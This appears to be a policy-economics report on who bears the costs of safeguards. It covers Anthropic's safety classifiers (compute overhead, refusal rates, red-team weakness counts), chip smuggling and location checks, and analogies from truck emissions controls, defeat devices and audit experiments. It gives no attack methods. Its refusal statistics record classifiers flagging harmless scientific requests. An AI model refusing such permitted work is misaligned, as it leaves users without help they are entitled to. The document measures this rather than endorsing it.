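Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the cost of its safety classifiers, which are AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot.

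A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters. If the old filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add about 0.8%. This figure is rough because Anthropic had changed its filters somewhat between the two papers.

| System | Computing cost of the filter (previous generation = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
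|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe in the last row is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. For a mid-sized open model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic's probe checked all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier for closer review.

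The cheaper system doesn't seem to protect less well than the previous generation. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found three or four at the previous generation's rate, though the improvement could be luck.

If a lab spends $5 on computing to produce a million tokens, the 2025 filters would add $1.19 and the newer system about 4 cents. If the lab passed half of the added cost on to customers, its price would rise by 59 cents with the 2025 filters but only 2 cents with the newer system, which is too little for most labs to bother changing their price lists.

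The saving on computing also made fixed costs more important. Anthropic's researchers first had to design and train the final system, and testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, which would come to about $350,000 at $200 an hour. A large lab can spread these fixed costs over billions of requests. A small lab can copy the published design but still has to train and test its own version, which is now a bigger problem for it than the computing bill.

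A lab can also filter more cheaply than its customers can. A probe needs the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents the model over the internet can't see. That company could still build the two-stage system without a probe, but the filter would need about eight times as much computing. This is a strong argument for requiring labs to filter, even if customers end up paying for it.

Customers already bear some of the burden of the filters, because the filters refuse some of their requests. In the last step in the table, the computing cost fell to an eighth, but the refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The two systems guarded different models, so the cheaper system may not have caused the increase. But a lab that saves on computing by accepting more false alarms shifts some of the burden to its customers in a way that wouldn't appear on their bills.

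Customers may also have to pay for part of an answer that the filter blocks. In 2025 Anthropic told developers in its documentation for Claude 4 models that it would bill them for output produced before a classifier stopped the response. These charges are small. A company that sends 10 million requests a month at 2 cents each, with 0.05% of them refused, would pay at most $100 for the 5,000 refusals. If each refusal led to a $5 customer-support call, however, the company would spend $25,000 on those calls.

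Customers differ widely from the average. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A biology start-up probably gets many more refusals than a travel agency, although both pay the same price per token.

These figures cover one lab's filters for one group of dangers. OpenAI also uses a cheap first filter to decide which conversations about biology need a closer look, so its costs may be similar. Labs also pay staff to investigate misuse, and some pay outside evaluators.

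### How much smuggling there is

Most of the evidence on evasion concerns chips and dates from a period when location checks were optional or absent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

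Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It started with reported cases of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

The agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on weak data. The first assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the diversion, a guess informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and called the data on sellers' stock "patchy and likely unreliable".

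Trade statistics also fit the idea that smuggling through Malaysia is a large business. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people over a scheme in which an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At least $510 million of these allegedly went illegally to China (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). In October the department announced the arrest of a technology company's owner (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Faisal counts eleven people charged in four federal cases since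 November 2025, two of whom have pleaded guilty.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including employees of the server maker Supermicro, in a smuggling case involving 130 advanced servers. The prosecutors described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). These are allegations, but they are another reason for caution about the company attestations that the Chip Security Act would accept, because the person who prepares an attestation could be involved in the smuggling.

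In November, 15 security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate what Nvidia knew about smuggling. A source familiar with the matter told NBC News that Nvidia is not the target of any existing national security investigation. Still, the request illustrates how tracking can add to Nvidia's legal risk, apart from any software costs. Under US export law, a company that knows a customer is diverting its chips and keeps selling to it can be liable. With tracking, Nvidia learns more about diversion and has more sales decisions to defend.

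Smugglers have so far been motivated by the higher resale price in China, not by the cost of a location check. Epoch AI reports that chips can resell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $30,000 chip brings in an extra $15,000 to $30,000. That incentive is the same whether a check costs $2 or $75, and whoever pays for it. Smugglers' decisions depend instead on how likely the check is to stop the sale.

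Suppose a smuggler who gets caught loses the chips and nothing else. If the chips resell for 1.5 times what they cost, smuggling stays profitable until the authorities seize a third of them, and if they resell for twice the cost, until the authorities seize half. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of a quarter is below both, and it includes cases discovered only after the chips had arrived. The threat of prison and of losing future supplies must therefore provide much of the deterrence. Location checks could strengthen both threats by identifying the buyer sooner.

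Stopping the smuggling would not cut off all of China's outside supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, including chips they use through the cloud. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that.

### Would tracking drive buyers away?

Chipmakers' main objection to tracking is that it would send foreign buyers to Huawei, and the closest thing to a test of that claim comes from China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off features in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. China then restricted imports of the H20, even though the United States had just allowed Nvidia to sell it there again.

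Nvidia may therefore have lost sales over suspicion of tracking before it tracked anything. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it could have restricted imports for that reason alone. China also accounts for less of Nvidia's sales than it once did. Nvidia is allowed to sell its H200 chips there if the US government receives 25% of the proceeds, but its revenue forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Most of the customers it could still lose are in other countries.

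Huawei can't supply many of them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, so it could replace only that small share of Nvidia's output even if it exported every chip. The figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get memory chips from abroad. The objection is stronger in the longer term, since Huawei plans large improvements by 2030.

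For now, AMD may be a greater threat. It sells advanced AI chips from the United States, and Nvidia's new contract terms don't apply to AMD's customers. A neocloud that objected to Fleet Intelligence could buy from AMD instead of a Chinese supplier. A law that covered both companies would remove this problem for Nvidia. That might be part of why Nvidia has softened its position on export controls, though this is only a guess.

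Some lost sales would mean that the policy was working. Nvidia or its distributors are paid for a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or later goes to China. If location checks put smugglers out of business, their orders will disappear. While chips are scarce, somebody else will probably buy the chips. Once supply is plentiful, Nvidia's sales to Malaysia could fall, and it would be hard to tell from the total whether the lost customers were smugglers or legitimate buyers.

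Recent sales don't show whether requiring Fleet Intelligence will drive customers away. Nvidia's revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195% in the year to October 2026, but buyers who disliked the software didn't have to install it. Nvidia didn't make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds until 30 November. Many of the chips those companies receive over the next few months were ordered before then, so any loss of customers will take a while to appear in sales.

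### What list prices can't show

A price list doesn't show whether Nvidia or its customers pay for a check added to a chip. If a chip costs $30,000 both before and after Nvidia adds a $100 check, Nvidia may have absorbed the cost. But if Nvidia would otherwise have cut the price to $29,900, the customer is paying for the check.

Anthropic's prices also don't show how much its safeguards cost. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against weapons requests, including classifiers. It charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, the same as for Claude 3 Opus a year earlier. In November 2025 it launched Opus 4.5, which also had the stronger protection, at $5 and $25. That two-thirds drop reflected differences between the models, cheaper ways to run them, and price cuts by competitors.

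Nobody could find the cost of checking chips in Nvidia's accounts either. The company expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. On its forecast revenue of $130 billion, a drop of three percentage points is worth about $4 billion. Checking half a million chips at $100 each would cost $50 million, about one-eightieth as much.

A better method is to compare firms that a rule covers with similar firms that it doesn't. Nvidia's new requirement allows this in principle, because foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence and American ones need not. But even a cost of $100 per chip, spread over three years of constant rental, comes to less than half a cent an hour on a chip that rents for $2 an hour. Washington's new licensing rule, which is also easier on American companies, took effect only 11 days before Nvidia's announcement, so if foreign neoclouds raise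 their prices this winter, either rule could be the cause.

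## Statistical studies of emissions controls

Vehicle emissions controls are probably the closest existing match to a mechanism embedded in a chip, and there are decades of data on them. The manufacturer installs the device at the factory and the buyer pays for it, but most of the benefit goes to other people who breathe the air. Many buyers would take the same truck without the device if it cost less.

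On a modern diesel truck, a filter catches soot and a second system removes nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The second system sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust, where a catalyst turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The owner has to buy the fluid and repair the sensors, pumps and heaters. If the fluid runs out, software cuts the engine's power. A truck's controls impose all four kinds of cost that a chip check could: development, hardware, running costs and lost performance.

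### How much of the cost reaches buyers

Spain's electricity market gives an unusually clear measure of how much of a cost increase companies pass on to customers. Under the European Union's carbon market, a power station needs a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so its costs rise with the permit price. In *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2014), Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant compared permit prices with the prices in Spain's hourly power auctions and with the companies' own bids. The companies passed on almost all of the cost, because electricity users barely respond to the price in any given hour, most of the plants that set the price faced similar cost increases, and the auctions let prices adjust at once.

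Sharat Ganapati, Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (2020) that American manufacturers passed on a smaller share of energy cost increases, though still most. Regions generate their electricity from different fuels, so a rise in the price of gas or coal raises some factories' energy costs more than others'. The economists used those differences to estimate the effect on the prices manufacturers charged. A factory whose energy bill rises more than its competitors' has less room to raise its own price.

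If every provider faces the same rule, cloud computing sold by the hour at market rates somewhat resembles Spanish electricity, and providers can probably pass much of the compliance cost on to customers. A Malaysian neocloud that must meet conditions its American competitor escapes is more like a factory with higher energy costs than its rivals, and would probably have to absorb more of the cost itself.

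However, both studies look at costs that rise with output. An emissions system adds a lump sum to the price of a machine, and a buyer can avoid that cost for years by keeping the old machine.

### Prices under the 2027 truck standard

American trucks will soon provide a new case to study. In 2023 EPA tightened the nitrogen oxide limit for heavy engines from 200 to 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour, starting with model year 2027, and required much longer warranties on the emissions equipment. In July 2026 it proposed to keep the limit but drop the longer warranties. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), a fact sheet, says the change would preserve nearly 90% of the expected cut in nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers could also pay a penalty to sell engines that exceed the limit.

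Dills (2026), in *Buy now?*, reports price forecasts by Dan Moyer, an analyst at the freight forecasting company FTR:

| Type of 2027 engine | Forecast surcharge |
|---|---|
| Meets the new limit | $8,000–12,000 |
| Misses the limit, covered by credits for early compliance | $8,000–12,000 |
| Misses the limit, manufacturer pays the penalty | $6,000–7,000 |

Manufacturers have reason to add the surcharge in the second row even to an engine covered by credits, which may not need all the new equipment. A credit used on one engine can't cover another, so using it has a cost even if the manufacturer earned it years ago. Spanish power companies raised their prices for the same reason, although they had received many of their permits free. Credits are also hard to buy, and engine makers have traded them with one another only four times since model year 2012, despite uneven holdings. By the end of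 model year 2024, Daimler held about 17,600 tonnes of credits that it could use under the new limits, and Cummins held about 1,500.

In the third row, Moyer forecasts full pass-through, meaning that manufacturers will charge buyers for the whole penalty. The Clean Air Act requires that the penalty not leave manufacturers that comply at a disadvantage. EPA's technical analysis of the penalties, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), estimates that meeting the limit costs $6,202 for a typical heavy engine. Parts account for $2,930 of this, overhead and profit for about $1,230, and extra exhaust fluid over the truck's life for $2,041. The fluid is included because a buyer would pay more for an engine that uses less of it. A penalty of about $6,200 should therefore cancel the advantage of skipping the equipment.

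If Moyer's forecasts are right, though, that penalty is too low. A truck with a penalty engine would cost $1,000 to $6,000 less than one that meets the limit, and its owner would save about another $2,000 on fluid. Manufacturers that had complied would lose sales to those that hadn't.

A government could offer chip designers the same choice by charging a fee for each chip exported without a location check. This would help a designer that needed another year to finish its firmware. But a $100 fee would not stop a smuggler who expects to make an extra $15,000 on each chip.

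Pass-through is also hard to calculate from the forecast surcharges alone, because the cost of compliance is uncertain. The surcharge on an engine that meets the limit is two to three times the roughly $4,200 that EPA estimates for parts, overhead and profit. Four companies make 97% of the heaviest engines, so they may have the market power to raise prices by more than their costs. EPA's estimate may also be too low, as truck dealers say its earlier ones were.

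### Who pays for the warranty

The 2023 rule required manufacturers to guarantee the emissions equipment on the heaviest trucks for 10 years or 450,000 miles, whichever came first. The proposal would return the guarantee to 5 years or 100,000 miles. A long-haul truck covers about 105,000 miles a year, so its guarantee would last about one year instead of four.

A warranty allocates liability by making the manufacturer pay for repairs, and the manufacturer recovers the expected cost in the price of the truck. Early forecasts of the price increase for 2027 trucks, which included the cost of longer warranties, exceeded $20,000, according to Fleet Maintenance's *As EPA27 approaches, fleets still fighting through regulatory fog*.

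EPA advertises the shorter warranty as a saving of up to $6,000 per truck, but that figure leaves out the repairs that owners would have to pay for. EPA's draft impact analysis, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), estimates that the change would save $37 billion in warranty costs through 2055 and add $25 billion in operating costs. The added operating costs would offset about two-thirds of the saving. The warranty saving on a heavy diesel engine is $5,358, so if the same proportion applied, the owner would be only about $1,700 better off.

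The change would also increase pollution, by about 40,000 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2040, because EPA assumes that owners look after the equipment less well once they have to pay for it. In its model, a truck's emissions stay at the level of a new truck until the warranty ends. They then rise in a straight line until the end of the engine's "useful life", the period for which it is supposed to meet the limit:

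emissions = emissions when new × (1 + s × f).

Here s goes from 0 at the end of the warranty to 1 at the end of the useful life. The factor f adds up the possible faults, each weighted by how common it is and how much it increases emissions. A failed nitrogen oxide system raises a truck's emissions by about 3,400%, so if that were the only fault and 2% of trucks had it, f would be about 0.68. A heavy truck from model year 2030 reaches the end of its useful life at about age six. At age three, s would be 0 under the long warranty and 0.4 under the short one, so average emissions would be 27% higher under the short warranty.

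This is an assumption about how owners behave, not a measurement. The model also uses tampering and poor maintenance to stand in for ordinary wear, so the 40,000 tons don't show how many owners would neglect their trucks. The basic incentive is believable, though, and applies to chips. A data centre that has to pay for its own repairs might leave a faulty location check broken, especially if the chip still works.

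EPA's decision has come very late for a standard that applies to 2027 engines. Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reported that fleets were still waiting for the final rule on 16 November 2026. Eight days later, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) still called the rules "down-to-the-wire". Manufacturers have therefore had to plan their 2027 prices without knowing how long their warranties would have to last.

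### Buying early

A pre-buy is a purchase made early to avoid a cost that a coming rule will add. Suppose a truck costs $150,000 and the buyer borrows at 8% a year. Buying early then costs about $1,000 a month in interest, so avoiding a $10,000 surcharge could justify buying up to ten months ahead. The real limit is shorter because the buyer may not need the truck yet.

The best-studied case is the 2007 standard, which led manufacturers to add soot filters to heavy trucks. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly American sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season, and compared the predictions with actual sales. Buyers bought several thousand more trucks than predicted in each of the months before the standard took effect, and about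 the same number fewer in the months afterwards.

Sales could have risen in 2006 for some other reason, and this method has no comparison group to rule that out. *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022), a study by the consultancy ERM, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standard didn't cover. Sales of heavy trucks were 38% higher than expected in the second half of 2006, and production was 65% higher, but neither fell significantly in the first half of 2007. Freeman and colleagues argue that a real pre-buy only moves sales from one period to another, so a slump has to follow. They conclude that something else probably caused the rise.

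Their own checks weaken that conclusion. When they moved the start of the standard to July 2007, the date they attribute to Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, and compared a full year on each side, sales were 19% above expectations before and 12% below afterwards, both statistically significant. A delayed slump would make sense if dealers spent the first months of 2007 selling trucks with older engines. But Freeman and colleagues point out that truck sales also tend to fall before a recession, and one began at the end of 2007, so the coming recession could also have contributed to the slump.

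Environmental groups paid for the ERM study, a response to the industry's claim that emissions rules eliminate jobs. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also worked for an environmental group, the Environmental Defense Fund, so sympathy for regulation doesn't explain the disagreement. Some pre-buying before 2007 seems likely, but its size is uncertain. The ERM study is more convincing on jobs, since employment at truck manufacturers did not change significantly under any of the dates tested.

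Other standards produced no such pattern. The ERM study found sales 24% below expectations both before and after the 2010 standard took effect, but the weak economy could easily have hidden any pre-buy.

The 2027 standard seems to be causing a small pre-buy. Moyer told a conference in September that orders for 2026 were 120% above the previous year and called this a "modest" pre-buy. Demand for freight was also improving, which would have raised orders anyway. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an analyst at ACT Research, another forecasting company, had expected no large pre-buy because fleets still had spare trucks and thin profits. By September, manufacturers had probably sold all the trucks they could build in 2026, and they were close to selling out of surcharge-free engines for the first quarter of 2027. Dealers still had some trucks in stock, so late buyers could avoid the surcharge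 but had few to choose from.

Fear that a new device will be unreliable can also lead buyers to order trucks early, even when the device is cheap. Kevin Otto, who runs 16 trucks from Minnesota, told the conference that he had ordered four this year without necessarily needing them. He remembered the 2010 engines, which broke down so often that he had to leave trucks in distant cities because nobody had the parts.

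A compliance cost of $100 per AI chip would cause hardly any pre-buying. At 8% interest, owning a $30,000 chip early costs $200 a month, so avoiding the $100 would justify buying only about two weeks early. Foreign buyers who think the check might shut down a data centre by mistake have a much stronger reason to buy early, as do smugglers who want chips that can't report their location. The June draft of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to write its requirements, and these buyers could use that year to stock up.

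Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing standards in or giving credits for early compliance, so that the price doesn't jump all at once. This works for buyers who want to save money, but less well for chips, because a gradual start gives smugglers more time to collect chips without the check.

### Keeping old machines longer

Higher prices for new vehicles also keep old ones on the road. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht's study of car emissions standards. If a new truck costs $10,000 more, an owner whose old truck needs a $7,000 repair may fix it instead of replacing it.

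Old vehicles can pollute so much more than new ones that a few delayed replacements cancel the benefit of many cleaner vehicles. A diesel pickup from the 1980s emitted about 50 times as much nitrogen oxide per mile as a modern one. If a new standard cut a modern pickup's emissions by 80%, one owner who kept a 1980s pickup for another year because of the higher price would cancel that year's benefit from about 60 new pickups driven the same distance.

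In the model by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, a higher purchase price makes trucks last longer, but higher running costs for new trucks can lengthen or shorten truck lives. Pre-buying temporarily shortens them, because the trucks that fleets buy early replace the oldest ones in service. But the trucks bought early then run for years without the new equipment, so pollution could rise or fall overall.

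A $100 check would lead few cloud providers to keep old chips, since new chips do far more work for the same electricity. The larger problem is that a rule for new chips doesn't cover old ones. For example, Nvidia's attestation service doesn't work on its Hopper chips, so anyone who wants to avoid the service can buy Hopper chips second-hand. If a rule made the newest chips harder to smuggle, the resale price of Hopper chips in China would probably rise.

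### Owners who remove the controls

Some owners pay for the emissions equipment and then take it off. The usual method is a "delete tune", a kind of defeat device. It is software that lets the engine run without its controls and keeps the dashboard's warning light off. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners had removed all the controls from 557,478 large diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019. The agency's enforcement staff arrived at the number in four steps:

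1. They collected sales records for 45 lines of delete tunes from 28 manufacturers.
2. They counted one truck for each tune sold, because manufacturers lock each copy to a single vehicle. This gave 352,109 trucks.
3. Some of the records came from distributors that sold only part of a product's total. The staff guessed that each source covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales and scaled the numbers up, which gave 557,478.
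4. They divided this by the roughly 3.8 million diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later that were on the road in 2016. The result was about 15%.

Without the guesses in the third step, the share is 9%. EPA also found 12 other product lines for which it had no sales data, and it left out trucks whose owners had reprogrammed the engine but kept the equipment, so the true number of tampered trucks could be higher. It could also be lower, because some buyers may never have installed their tunes. The 15% also compares eleven years of tampering with the trucks registered in a single year, although owners had scrapped some of the tampered trucks before that year and bought others after it. EPA says that the report is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationwide. The report supports the conclusion that tampering was widespread better than it supports the exact figure of 15%.

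In EPA's tests, removing all the controls increased nitrogen oxide emissions by a factor of 30 to 300. The agency calculated that the tampered pickups would cause as much pollution over their lives as 9 million extra trucks with working controls, more than twice the number in the fleet. Even with 85% uptake, most of the problem can therefore remain.

### Why running costs matter for evasion

An owner who removes the controls can't recover the money spent on the hardware, but can still save the cost of fluid, repairs and lost working days. EPA lists these costs among the main reasons for tampering, along with better fuel economy and more power. Free exhaust fluid would therefore give the owner a reason to leave the controls on, whereas a grant towards the purchase price would only help a buyer afford them.

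EPA estimates that a heavy truck meeting the 2027 limit will use about $18,600 of exhaust fluid over its lifetime, several times the price of the extra hardware. In 2020 the maximum federal civil penalty for an individual who tampered with a vehicle was $4,819. An owner who was certain to get caught could still save money by tampering, not counting the price of the software tune or any trouble with state inspections or resale.

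The federal government has mostly pursued the companies that make and sell defeat devices. In the few years up to late 2020, EPA settled more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices. Pursuing 30 manufacturers is much easier than finding half a million pickups. In January 2026, the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases over this kind of tampering. Civil penalties remain, but sellers no longer risk prison, and a company can treat a fine as a business expense.

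The power cuts were supposed to make owners keep buying fluid, but faulty sensors also slowed trucks whose owners had done nothing wrong. In March 2026, after collecting data on failures from 14 manufacturers, EPA told them they could replace the sensors that check the fluid's quality. Its July proposal would also replace the power cuts on new vehicles with warning sounds or lights.

In NRDC's *Coalition comments on EPA's proposed repeal of heavy duty truck pollution standards* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups objects that the proposal would badly weaken the 2023 standards, especially by ending the power cuts. Without the cuts, owners have less reason to keep buying exhaust fluid. But fewer owners might disable the emissions controls, since some do so out of frustration with breakdowns. EPA says it can't predict whether emissions would rise or fall. It cites research on seat-belt reminders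 to support the use of warnings, but the comparison is weak because fastening a seat belt is free and protects the driver, while exhaust fluid costs thousands of dollars and protects other people.

A chip that slows down after failing a location check would work much like a truck that slows down when it runs out of diesel exhaust fluid. If the check often failed by mistake, honest owners would look for ways to disable it, and their complaints could persuade a government to drop the penalty. A designer that wants a strict penalty should first make sure that nearly all failures are real.

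### Manufacturers that cheat

Manufacturers can defeat their own controls too. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. US authorities later accused Cummins of using defeat devices in engines for Ram pickups, and the company agreed to settle. Freeman and colleagues recount that, before the 2004 standard took effect, most makers of heavy truck engines settled with the government over engines that emitted too much at certain driving speeds. These manufacturers agreed to meet the new standard in October 2002, more than a year early.

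Owners who tamper with emissions controls decide separately and know what they are buying, but a manufacturer that cheats makes one decision for all the vehicles it sells, and most of its customers never find out. Cheating lets it save on equipment, or offer more power and lower fluid use than an honest competitor can. This can make price studies misleading. An economist who compared Volkswagen's prices before and after a new emissions limit might have concluded that the company was absorbing the cost of clean engines, when it was avoiding much of that cost.

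Cheating by a manufacturer is easier to expose in one respect. Every vehicle has the same software, so a few tests on the road rather than in the laboratory can reveal a problem in all of them. Nvidia checks its own chips, so a regulator could buy some through an ordinary reseller, move them to another country and see whether Nvidia's system detects the move.

### Where chips differ from trucks

A delete tune works because inspections can rely on the truck's own computer. With the warning light off, an inspector who checks only that computer may find nothing wrong. With attestation, a remote server checks the chip's software, so an altered version should fail. The owner can still disconnect the chip, but if the rule requires regular replies, a designer can notice when they stop.

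Honest chip owners also have much less to gain from tampering than truck owners do. A location check uses no fluid and takes almost no computing power, so a cloud provider in Brazil has little reason to remove it if false alarms are rare. The share of owners who tamper could easily be far below 15%, though a smuggler has far more to gain than a truck owner.

Even a low rate of evasion could do a lot of damage. Pollution from trucks is spread widely, with EPA finding invoices for delete parts in about 83% of American counties, whereas smuggled chips can end up in one building. If owners defeated the check on 3% of 500,000 exported chips, that would be 15,000 chips, enough for a large data centre. A regulator who saw 97% uptake might think the rule was working even if a single Chinese lab was using all 15,000.

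## Experiments on who pays the inspector and where a charge is collected

A regulator needs someone to count how many exported chips respond to their location checks. In most industries, the firm under inspection chooses and pays that person. Two studies give good reason to doubt the simplest theory, which implies that it doesn't matter who gets a bill. One is a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India, and the other compares American states that collect diesel tax from different kinds of firms.

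### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant picks and pays the auditor, so the court added safeguards against the conflict of interest. Auditors must have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, they can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify them for filing false reports.

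The safeguards didn't work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost roughly $800. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200, which is so low that some auditors can't have been taking the measurements.

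The economists and the regulator tested an alternative on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants into a new scheme for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The scheme had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
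3. Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants outside the scheme, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors who invent readings apparently pick numbers that pass without being suspiciously low.

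Across eight air and water pollutants, about 29% of readings at plants that paid their auditors directly were false passes. The scheme cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant in the scheme than at one that paid it directly.

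About six months after the last audits, the plants in the scheme also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For a common measure of organic waste in water, that is equivalent to about 43 milligrams per litre, at plants that averaged 191 against a limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which often remained above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

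The size of the average fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants outside the scheme had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of values shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were real, since the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants. About 30% of plants in the scheme also failed to file an audit each year, much like the other plants, and more honest auditing can't reveal pollution at plants that don't file.

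### Payment was only one of the changes

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show what would happen if a regulator changed only who paid. Duflo and colleagues didn't have enough plants to test each part separately.

A higher fee alone probably wouldn't have worked. Taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about $520 more than inventing the results, but the new fee was only $420 higher than the ordinary one. An auditor interested only in that year's income could have taken the larger fee and kept inventing results. The return visits made this risky, because the regulator could strike off an auditor whose results differed greatly from the engineers'.

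A central pool wouldn't have been enough either if plants could still choose their auditors, since auditors known to be lenient would get more work. Return visits would also have been weaker on their own, because an honest auditor could lose the client. The parts therefore seem to depend on one another, though this is inferred from the incentives, and the experiment didn't measure it.

There is some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. When these payments began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling throughout the first year. The timing is consistent with an effect of the payments, but nobody randomised their introduction, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed. The evidence for return visits is weaker. Auditors whose clients had recently had a return visit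 became more accurate at plants outside the scheme, where they previously had no reason to expect one.

The scheme also meant that plants didn't pay for their audits. A government copying it could charge the plants a fee and put the money in the pool. The auditor would be just as independent, since the plant couldn't withhold the fee or hire someone else. The experiment is therefore better evidence for taking the choice of inspector away from the inspected firm than for making taxpayers pay.

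Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the scheme at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive". They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme lasted longer than two years.

### Where states collect diesel tax

In the United States, diesel passes from large suppliers at fuel terminals to distributors and then to filling stations. Every state taxes diesel for road use, but states have differed over which of these firms must send in the money. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues used these differences, and changes in them over time, to study how much of the tax was passed on to drivers. They reported the results in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (2016), the published version of the 2013 paper on evasion and prices.

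Moving fuel tax collection from filling stations to firms higher in the supply chain substantially increased the share of the tax that appeared in pump prices, and also raised tax revenue. Higher revenue at the same tax rate suggests that sellers were paying tax on fuel they had previously hidden. The price increase alone might have reflected large suppliers' greater market power.

Competing stations pass on what they save by evading the tax to drivers through lower prices. If stations hide a fifth of their sales, a tax of 25 cents a gallon adds 20 cents to the pump price and raises an average of 20 cents a gallon for the state. If terminal suppliers pay the tax instead and hide only 4% of sales, both figures rise to 24 cents, even though the tax rate is the same.

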